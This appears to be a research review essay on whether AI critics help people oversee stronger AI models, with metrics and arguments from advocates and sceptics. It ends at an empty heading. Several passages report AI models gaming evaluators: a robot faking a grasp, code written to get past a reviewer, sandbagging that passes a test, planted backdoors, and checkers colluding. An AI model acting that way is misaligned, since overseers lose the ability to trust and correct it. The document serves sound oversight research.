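# Evidence on whether AI-assisted oversight keeps pace with AI capability

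## What assisted oversight is and why a capability gap may strain it

AI-assisted oversight is the use of AI models to help people judge the work of other AI models. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a program is safe to run might consult a second model's list of possible bugs. The practice is part of a field called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the field's problem as how to reliably supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

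The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model whose outputs are being judged. The evaluator is the person who judges them, though in many experiments a weaker model takes the person's place. An assistant is an AI model that helps the evaluator judge, and a critic is an assistant that points out specific flaws. The capability gap is how much better the policy is at the task than the evaluator is without help. It is an open question whether an assistant's help still leads the evaluator to sound verdicts as models improve and this gap widens.

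### Training on human judgments

Evaluators matter so much because developers train models on their verdicts. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learned a score r for each clip such that

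P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance of being preferred. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The policy then trains against the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human preference judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

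*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, then ranked the model's answers to each prompt. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and GPT-3 was trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. By 2023, RLHF was the central method for turning raw language models into usable products.

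Training a reward model on human comparisons is appealing because it requires little of people. Someone who could never program a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. But the reward model learns what people want only from these comparisons, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: the true quality of an output, such as whether a program works; the rating that a person with limited time gives it; and the reward model's imitation of that rating, which training directly increases. While people rate accurately, all three tend to rise together. Once some wrong outputs look right to the evaluator, training reinforces them just as it reinforces good ones, and favours them where they are easier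 to produce. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy trying to deceive. In OpenAI's early work, for example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Careless errors alone would do less damage than errors that evaluators share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. Shared errors do not, so training moves the policy towards the behaviour that evaluators mistakenly reward.

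In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish evaluator failures that better practice could fix from those it could not. The first group includes mistakes caused by haste, fatigue or a poor view of the scene. OpenAI, for example, added visual cues for depth so that people could tell when a robot only appeared to grasp an object. The second group arises because some tasks are too hard for people to judge well even with full information and ample time, and because people can be fooled by misleading answers. Casper and colleagues argue that these problems require either methods beyond RLHF or other safeguards around it. Assistance for evaluators is one candidate.

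### A reviewer with a list of possible bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. Its answer converts the path to its full form and checks whether the result starts with the characters "/safedir". This looks like the required check to a hurried reviewer. CriticGPT commented on the relevant line that an attacker could get past it with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A folder called /safedir_old would pass, because its name starts with the same characters.

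With the comment, the reviewer only has to confirm the hole, which takes one trial with a path like /safedir_old/passwords. Finding it without the comment would take some knowledge of how attackers abuse file paths and the patience to apply it line by line.

The reviewer still has to think through the critic's advice. The first remedy in CriticGPT's critique, a function that compares paths folder by folder, blocks the similarly named directory but does not address symbolic links, so applying it alone would fix only half the problem. A critic can also report a flaw that does not exist, which is a false alarm (or a "hallucinated bug" in some papers on critics), and cause the reviewer to waste time or reject a sound program. Or it can miss the real flaw while listing trivial ones, leaving the reviewer more confident in the code than if there had been no critique. The reviewer may then approve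 a flawed output, which is called a wrong acceptance.

Some assistants help without criticising anything. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) mentions chapter summaries, which let a person judge a summary of a book without reading the whole book. Experiments have focused mostly on critics, but critics have to be trained. CriticGPT learned through RLHF from contractors' ratings of its critiques, so help meant to make up for the limits of human judgment still depends on that judgment.

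### Recursive reward modeling

Six years earlier, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had proposed to address that circularity in steps, through recursive reward modeling. People train a first agent, A1, on a task whose results they can judge unaided. A1 then helps them judge the outputs of A2, which takes on a harder task. In general, agent A(k−1) assists the people who train agent A(k).

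Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Judging one draft means reading hundreds of pages, and training would need many drafts. So other agents extract the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. These tasks are narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can also train agents to do them. In another example, assistants check whether the experiments behind a machine-written research paper were sound and whether the text reports them accurately.

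The scheme relies on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They support this with an example from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. But this comparison makes human evaluation look more reliable than it is. A proposed trip contains everything needed to verify it, and the check never errs, whereas a novel or a research paper comes with no such procedure. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that a bare yes or no may be no easier to judge than to produce, and they recover the assumption by having the agent explain its answer.

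Even where the assumption holds, the scheme can fail at a single step. If the evaluator and the helpers neglect one aspect of the output, the new agent may change that aspect in any way. Small mistakes by one agent may also lead to larger ones in the training of the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate in this way or whether training could reduce them. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, trust in one agent could extend to the next, much as in a proof by induction. The person's share of the work shrinks as the steps proceed. McAleese and colleagues regard critique as only the first step of the scheme and do not know whether it can support the later ones.

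### Two forces in competition

Stronger models help this arrangement by writing better critiques, since they know more libraries, follow longer arguments and notice subtler slips. But they also strain it, because their own errors are harder to find, even if they may well make fewer. A model that can spot a crude mistake can often avoid making it, and training against an evaluator with a critic removes the kinds of mistake that the two can catch together. The remaining errors therefore tend to be the ones that the checks miss.

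The same AI model often both does the work and helps oversee it. OpenAI's coding system Codex uses one underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, expect the two abilities to improve in parallel. Even then, a writer and reviewer built on the same model may share blind spots, and the writer may learn to produce code that gets past the reviewer, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues monitor.

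Here, assistance scales if critiques improve enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding errors, so that the evaluator's verdicts stay about as reliable while the capability gap widens. It stalls if the critiques fall behind. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the Codex reviewer, Maja Trębacz argues much the same, that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, or control becomes unreliable. Even after assistance stalls, the assistance benefit (the evaluator's gain from having help) may stay positive while the missed-flaw rate (the share of flawed outputs whose flaw the evaluator does not find) rises.

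### Why human ability is the fixed term

McAleese and colleagues expect models and critics to keep getting more intelligent, but add, "Human intelligence will not." Developers can hire better experts or give them more time, but each such step improves human evaluation only once, while the models being evaluated keep improving. AI critics have to make up the difference with critiques that people can understand, because an evaluator who cannot follow a critique must either take it on trust or ignore it. Trębacz recalls several review comments on familiar code that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed they were right.

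People's ability to oversee AI may decline rather than stay fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill on which oversight depends. They build on what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the worse they cope when they have to step in. If the argument holds for AI agents, the capability gap widens both because AI improves and because its overseers become less able.

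The strain already shows in the AI companies' own software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite similar figures from OpenAI and Google, where AI writes 75% or more of new code. They also quote two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code any more, and another, known as roon, says he sees no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model Astra read what another copy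 has written.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, see length and complexity growing together, and call the person at the end of the chain the emerging weak link. When the problem is volume, it may be enough for an AI assistant to point to the relevant lines, because a competent reader will recognize the fault there. When the output is too difficult, the reader may still not see the fault after being shown where to look.

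### Why success on easy tasks leaves the question open

Results from tasks that people can already judge are limited evidence about how well assisted oversight works on tasks they can't. OpenAI made this point in 2022 about its early critic models, which commented on short summaries, noting that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. An evaluator can check each critique against the source text and discard the false alarms, so the critic saves search time and the evaluator has little need to trust it. This safeguard weakens when a task exceeds the evaluator's competence, and a fluent false alarm may then look just like a real flaw.

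The harder case is difficult to test. To score an evaluator, researchers need ground truth, a verdict on the output that does not depend on that evaluator. In fields such as chess or formal proof, a machine can often provide one. Elsewhere, such verdicts become scarce when the output is too hard for humans to judge. Researchers therefore create a capability gap artificially. Some use a weaker model as the evaluator. Others test whether non-experts with AI help can reach the verdicts of experts, a design known as sandwiching, or plant a flaw in the output and see whether the evaluator finds it. All these designs rely on somebody who already knows the answer, and overseers would have nobody in that position if the policy were more capable than every expert.

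## How to measure whether assistance keeps up

Suppose that a share f of a policy's outputs are flawed. An evaluator working alone finds the flaw in a share d₀ of those flawed outputs, and an evaluator with an assistant finds it in a share d₁. Three measures follow directly:

assistance benefit = d₁ − d₀

missed-flaw rate = 1 − d₁

undetected flaws per output = f × (1 − d₁)

The missed-flaw rate does not depend on how common flawed outputs are, whereas the number of undetected flaws per output also falls when the policy makes fewer mistakes.

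In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had some people write summaries with a hidden flaw and others look for it. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with critiques from a model, so the benefit was 18 percentage points and the missed-flaw rate with help was 55%. Undetected flaws per output isn't a useful measure here because every summary was written to contain a flaw.

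Measuring false alarms requires sound outputs as well:

false-alarm rate a = sound outputs in which the evaluator reports a flaw / all sound outputs

Saunders and colleagues report a different measure, the share of critiques that are valid, which barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it. But readers with help wrote many more critiques. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

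The last measure leaves the evaluator out and compares two skills of a model:

critique-to-generation ratio = c / g

Here g is the share of tasks for which the model gives a sound answer, and c is the share of flawed answers in which it finds a real flaw.

### Three generations of a policy

The table follows an imaginary policy through three generations, each better at the task than the last.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
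|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Detection without help | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Detection with help | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| Assistance benefit | 25 points | 30 points | 20 points |
| Missed-flaw rate with help | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Undetected flaws per output | 10% | 8% | 7% |

In the second generation, for example, 20 of every 100 outputs are flawed and the evaluator with help finds 12 of them, which leaves 8. The benefit rises and then falls. Oversight looks successful if measured by undetected flaws per output, which fall throughout, but not if measured by the missed-flaw rate, which nearly triples. It would also be accurate to report that help multiplies detection by 1.5, then by 2, then by 3, but that multiplier grows because unaided detection falls sharply.

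Undetected flaws become less common only because the policy improves, not because assistance does. Without assistance, evaluators would miss 20, 14 and 9 flaws per 100 outputs in the three generations. Assistance therefore reduces the number missed by 10 in the first generation, 6 in the second and only 2 in the third.

### Everyday usefulness and rare, serious flaws

For everyday work, undetected flaws per output is the measure to use, provided that most flaws do about the same amount of harm and people can repair them later. A team that uses the third model for routine reports is left with fewer errors per report than a team that uses the first. But the total number of errors also depends on how much work the model produces. If the third model produces one and a half times as much as the first, slightly more flaws get through in total (10.5 against 10), and Anthropic reports a far larger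 increase in code than that.

The missed-flaw rate matters more when a single flaw could do serious harm, such as a security hole in a power station's software. If the hole is as hard to spot as the third model's average flaw, the evaluator with AI assistance misses it seven times in ten. Flawed outputs are rare, but that is little reassurance because nobody has a good estimate of how often the worst ones occur.

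Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish minimising expected loss from setting a floor on detection. An organisation can set a floor even if it doesn't know how often the rare event happens. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that rely on an automated checker which sometimes fails. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. But while the checker is out of action, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%, because the first organisation's staff have kept less of their own skill.

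An overall missed-flaw rate can also obscure how often people miss the most serious flaws. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped readers report more flaws at every level of severity, but most of the increase was in minor ones.

The missed-flaw rate also matters in training, because accepting a flawed answer rewards the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats wrong acceptances as the most important error in training for this reason. Wrongly rejecting a sound answer only withholds a reward.

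### The price of false alarms

Evaluators can find more flaws without judging any better, just by becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which grew up around tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates the two with a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Gan and Gan give the example of reviewers who find 50.0% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so their d′ is 1.645. If the same reviewers accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they find 78.9% of errors and their d′ stays the same. An experiment that recorded only detection could therefore show a gain of 29 percentage points from an assistant that only made reviewers more willing to flag errors.

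Accuracy takes both kinds of error into account. Help changes it by

f × (d₁ − d₀) − (1 − f) × (a₁ − a₀)

In the first generation of the example, the false-alarm rate could rise by almost 17 percentage points before assistance made the evaluator less accurate. In the third, where 90% of outputs are sound, a rise of just over 2 percentage points would cancel the gain.

But evaluators who rarely object can have misleadingly high accuracy. Anyone who approves all of the third model's outputs is right 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "sound" and "flawed". Each F1 score combines the share of outputs given that verdict that deserve it with the share of outputs deserving it that receive it. Approving everything earns a macro-F1 of only about 0.47.

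False alarms also become a bigger problem for a critic as the policy improves. If a critic flags 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, 80% of its flags are correct when 40% of outputs are flawed. Once the policy improves enough that only 10% of outputs are flawed, just 40% of the same critic's flags are correct.

In daily use, every flag costs somebody's attention. Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's code reviewer to make the comments that maximise

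P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a bug would waste ten hours later, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm does the equivalent of another half hour's damage, then a comment is worth making if it has at least about a 10% chance of being right. A comment on a typo that would save six minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right. For daily use, Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs so that programmers would trust it. For the automated checks used in training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. The detection rate of a deployed reviewer may therefore understate what the same model could find.

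### Why a falling ratio can hide progress

The ratio of critique success to generation success can fall even when critique failures shrink by a larger factor than generation failures. If generation success rises from 0.50 to 0.80 between two successive models, and critique success from 0.60 to 0.88, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Yet generation failures become 2.5 times rarer, going from 50% to 20%, and critique failures 3.3 times rarer, going from 40% to 12%. The ratio has little room to rise when generation success is high. With generation at 0.80, even perfect critique would only bring it to 1.25.

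Log-odds avoid the ceiling. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which can grow without limit as p approaches 1. The gap between the two skills is

ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(g / (1 − g))

This difference is 0.405 − 0, or about 0.41, for the first model and 1.992 − 1.386, or about 0.61, for the second. On this scale, critique's lead is larger for the second model.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when the model scores them and discards the worst. This gain has the same ceiling, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point. They therefore also divided the gain by the distance to a perfect score. With some scoring methods, this relative gain rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, while the absolute gain showed no such trend.

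A shrinking gap may even be a sign that both skills are near their maximum. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that they could recognise a fact before they could recall it. The gap between the two abilities usually closed as both approached their maximum. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same stages on real stock prices and basketball scores, and the stage depended on how well the training data were likely to cover them. Recognising a fact is simpler than explaining what is wrong with an argument, but the warning about shrinking gaps applies to both.

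Davidson and colleagues also subtract the score a model could get by always giving whichever verdict is more often correct. Without this correction, scores on yes-or-no checking would be inflated relative to scores on open questions, because guessing gets half of a balanced set right.

Some problems with the comparison remain even with log-odds. As generation improves, the easy mistakes disappear, so the second model has to critique harder ones than the first. Saunders and colleagues partly avoid this problem with their generator-discriminator-critique (GDC) gaps, which compare the skills by how well each helps to choose between answers to the same question. Another problem is that a model that checks better than it generates may still not help its evaluator. Elasky and colleagues found this advantage in all five of their pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, but a critic helped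 the judge in only three.

### What scaling, delay and stalling would look like

The trend should run along the capability gap, because release dates do not show how far a policy is ahead of its evaluators. Some researchers put both sides on an Elo scale and compare how fast their ratings rise. With the false-alarm rate held steady, these shapes would mean different things:

- Scaling: the missed-flaw rate with help stays level or falls while the rate without help rises. The benefit then grows by at least as much as unaided detection falls.
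- Delay: the missed-flaw rate with help rises as well, but reaches each level a steady distance after the rate without help. The benefit grows at first and shrinks later.
- Stalling: that distance shrinks, and the two rates converge near 100%. Even so, undetected flaws per output may keep falling if the policy makes fewer mistakes.

If detection holds up only because false alarms are rising, assistance has not scaled in this sense.

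The imaginary policy looks like a case of delay, because evaluators with help find 30% of the third generation's flaws, the same share they found without help in the second. But the benefit of help also fell from 30 to 20 percentage points, which could equally be the start of stalling. Testing a fourth generation would help distinguish the two. Evaluators with help should find 10% of its flaws if the delay stays at one generation, and less if assistance is stalling.

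Real data would be noisier. If each detection rate came from a separate set of 100 flawed outputs, the 10-point fall in the benefit would have a standard error of almost 9 points. Finding 100 flawed outputs from the third generation would mean checking about 1,000 outputs. Planting flaws, which Gan and Gan suggest when natural errors are too rare, would reduce the number to check, but it measures detection only of the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

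### What can distort the measurements

Assistance can't help much when a task is easy. An evaluator who finds 95% of flaws alone can gain at most 5 percentage points, and Saunders and colleagues say their own task left little room for improvement for this reason. A larger benefit on a harder task may only reflect the greater room for improvement. In the table, the benefit rises from 25 to 30 points between the first two generations, but the share of otherwise missed flaws that evaluators find with assistance falls from 50% in the first generation to 43% in the second and 22% in the third.

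The unaided evaluator also changes over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hired people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's model Gemini. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, and by then the form of assistance that had worked best no longer made a significant difference. Unaided performance may also fall when people stop practising. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. When unaided performance falls, an assistant seems to add more even if it has not improved.

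Unknown ground truth is a more serious problem, because the measurement error it causes tends to grow with the capability gap. Suppose the third generation produces 100 flawed outputs. Evaluators with help find 30, and a panel of experts finds 50, including those 30. If the researchers take the panel's verdicts as ground truth, they will report a missed-flaw rate of 40% when the real one is 70%. If only the critic notices a real flaw, they will also record it as a false alarm.

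Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind in one of their tests, which measured how many known bugs the reviewer recovered but could not show whether new findings were correct. They also say that there is no clean, direct way to measure whether the reviewer keeps its advantage over the model that writes the code, so they rely on proxies, such as how often the reviewer finds something worth fixing. But the number of flaws found per output can fall either because the model makes fewer flaws or because its flaws are harder to see. In the table, helped evaluators catch 30, then 12, then 3 flaws per 100 outputs. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the policy had become ten times more reliable, when it had become four times more reliable and its flaws had become harder to see.

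Evaluators may also just copy the assistant. When the assistant is the better judge, copying raises their accuracy, but they no longer provide an independent check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation might lead human raters to always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, readers edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they adopted, which could mean the critiques were good or the readers were uncritical.

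Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, take copying to its extreme in an imaginary scheme called OpenTrust, where the judge believes whatever the stronger model says. Because current models usually give the right answer, OpenTrust would score better than real oversight by a weak judge. They propose a measure that it cannot win:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

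Here p(true) is the judge's confidence in the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference in natural logarithms of 0.29. Under OpenTrust both confidences are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by telling the truth.

With human evaluators, it helps to measure accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. Jain and colleagues did this for sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. When its verdict was right, showing people the verdict, evidence and reasoning raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and overall there was no significant gain. Search results and quoted evidence alone raised accuracy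 to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Evaluators can check their assistant's claims carefully and still do no better than the assistant alone. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that benefited from a critic usually checked its objections, yet they scored within three points of the critic itself. An experiment therefore also needs to score the assistant alone. Gan and Gan suggest a stricter test, based on the fact that d′² adds across independent sources of evidence. If the d′² of assisted evaluators is less than the sum of their unassisted d′² and the assistant's, either the two notice much the same things or the evaluators are not making full use of the assistant's evidence, for example because they defer to the assistant.

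Finally, the benefit may come from saved time. For example, if reviewers with ten minutes find 50% of flaws alone and 75% with help, but would find 73% alone without hurrying, then help mostly substitutes for more time. That lets them review more output, but not more difficult output. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit, and help barely changed how long readers took, so saved time is unlikely to explain their result.

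## What advocates and sceptics of critique-based oversight predict

The people who argue about AI-assisted oversight have mostly written essays, and few of them forecast a missed-flaw rate. Their arguments still imply forecasts.

Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, set out the advocates' case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted to build an AI system that does alignment research (research on how to make AI systems do what people intend) while people check its work. The plan relies on recursive reward modeling, which depends on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike writes that the scheme "won't scale indefinitely", but in effect he predicts that it will work for a long time. It only has to last until people can use it to supervise a lot of alignment research.

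### The case that checking is easier

Most of Leike's evidence comes from ordinary life. He notes that people can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in and can compare phones they couldn't build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total, yet review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. They agree on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

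If a quarter of papers are accepted, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is only 14.5 points above chance. Committees can also agree because they miss the same flaws. Leike himself points out that poor nutritional supplements flood the market because few buyers can test whether a product contains what its label claims.

Critique-based oversight needs a narrower assumption, that an evaluator can tell whether each flaw a critic reports is real, without having to judge the whole output unaided. Saunders and colleagues describe a key assumption that judging the help is simpler than judging the original task. For example, confirming a bug is easier than finding one. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to expect that critics will find the bugs: writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-aimed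 guesses and tests. If this is right, and writers and reviewers improve in parallel as Trębacz and colleagues expect, critics should keep finding a large share of the policy's flaws, and evaluators should keep confirming them.

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes an assistant that depends less on human ratings. The plan, from the research organisation Transluce, is to train the assistant to predict the results of many experiments on the model it oversees, each written as a short Python program. One example tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The program gives the model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. A second model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher. Running the program supplies the correct result for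 training, and a person can rerun it to check what the assistant reports.

If this works, missed-flaw rates should stay low for any question that an experiment can settle, even as the capability gap widens. But running a program shows only what the program outputs. Someone still has to decide whether a gap of 1.5 points amounts to sandbagging, and the second model may rate the answers inaccurately. A model that recognises both versions as tests could also do equally badly on both and so pass.

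### Where the analogy with complexity theory holds and fails

Leike's formal argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not to solve.

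A standard example is 3-SAT. The problem is a long formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause is true. No known method does this quickly for all large formulas, but checking a proposed answer only means going through the clauses. In the version Saunders and colleagues used, a critique names one false clause, which the evaluator can confirm by checking three letters. This makes 3-SAT a very favourable case for critiques. But Saunders and colleagues chose their synthetic tasks partly because critiques were easier to evaluate than answers, so the tasks can't show how common that situation is.

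NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, and nothing guarantees that the tasks people most want to oversee are among them, so the belief that P differs from NP doesn't show that those tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. Checking that it has no security hole is harder, because the checker has to consider everything an attacker might try. One successful attack proves that a hole exists, but there is usually no comparably short proof that none does. An evaluator can therefore confirm a hole that a critic finds, but if the critic finds nothing, the evaluator has to guess how thorough the search was. The critic is also at a disadvantage if the policy is trying to hide something, because the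 critic has to look everywhere and the policy needs only one good hiding place.

Some things are easier to make than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops. Leike's own examples are a signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate, and an encrypted picture of a dog, which is easy to produce but very hard to recognise as a picture of a dog.

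Advocates reasonably reply to such examples that evaluators don't have to accept whatever they are given. They can insist on a program that obviously stops, or one that comes with a proof they can follow, and reject the rest. Leike applies the same reasoning to code that relies on a certain large number being prime when the policy can offer only something like intuition as evidence. The assistant may be unable to show that the number has a divisor, but it can point out that the evidence is missing, so the evaluator rejects the code. This works whether the policy is honest or deceptive. It also means rejecting good code whenever the intuition was right, so it keeps the missed-flaw rate down by allowing more false alarms. Leike thinks alignment research could tolerate even a large loss of this kind.

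Leike is less confident about flaws planted on purpose. A malicious model could hide a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. Evaluators also can't run a program to see what it does if they fear that running it is dangerous. In that case, he suggests, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

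Checking an output can be too hard for an evaluator even when it is easier than producing one. Suppose that checking takes 60% of the skill needed to produce the output, and that an unaided evaluator has a skill of 100. The evaluator can keep up with a policy whose skill is at most 167. If an assistant adds 40% of the policy's skill to the evaluator's, the limit rises to 500. The limit disappears only if the assistant adds at least 60%. Real skill isn't a single number, but the principle that checking is easier than producing supports only a prediction that oversight will fall behind later than it otherwise would. For assistance to scale, people must also be able to make better judgments as critiques improve.

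### Why sceptics expect the help to run out

Sceptics doubt that people can reliably verify the flaws a critic points out. *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if people can work out all the effects of an AI system's plan before carrying it out, the system must be much weaker than people in that field. People therefore couldn't fully check any plan good enough to matter. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. An evaluator might likewise fail to understand a critic's explanation of a flaw. If so, evaluators will confirm fewer of the real flaws they are shown as the capability gap widens.

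Yudkowsky also argues that optimising a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* makes the same objection to having AI do alignment research, and concludes that evaluation loses its advantage over generation once developers reward research for looking promising to a human reviewer. If they are right, the missed-flaw rate should rise as a model is trained against an evaluator, even if the model becomes no more capable in other respects.

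Two more of Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to test on present models. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to cooperate, so a checker might approve a harmful design in return for a share of the gains. He also expects sudden jumps in capability that break many safeguards at about the same time. If so, a flat rate of missed flaws in present models would be poor evidence about the rate in future models.

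John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the trouble starts much earlier, when AI is only slightly more capable than people. In the discussion of his *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), he argues that overseers won't know which questions to ask. Another researcher had suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of its plan. Wentworth objects that the plan could have effects that people would never notice but would hate if they did. He says that asking the AI which questions matter doesn't help, because people couldn't judge its answer without knowing what matters.

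AI critics may help people notice some side effects they would otherwise miss. A commenter called William_S suggested that developers could reward a model for critiques that leave people unhappy with a proposed action, which would encourage it to raise side effects nobody had asked about. He conceded that the model might also talk people out of good actions, which a second critic or a debate would have to prevent, and he called the problem hard but potentially tractable. The approach depends on whether people can tell real side effects from invented ones.

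Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that the delegator's incompetence is a major bottleneck. He thinks most of the goods in his house have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes his neck sore only hours later, and he then has to work out why. Since buyers overlook such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them, and he expects outsourced alignment research to go wrong in the same way. Several readers objected that noticing a chair is uncomfortable is still easier than building a better one. Wentworth replied that outsourcing fails if people's survival depends on even one property they can't verify. His argument therefore concerns how often people miss the most serious flaws.

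One measurable limit of critique-based oversight is that a model may detect that an answer is flawed but be unable or unwilling to explain the flaw, which makes it a poor assistant. The discriminator-critique gap measures how much better a model is at recognising bad answers than at explaining what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues, who describe this limit, found no clear trend of the gap narrowing in larger models. Leike found it encouraging that the gap was small but worrying that it didn't shrink.

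### Hope for the method and alarm about the outcome

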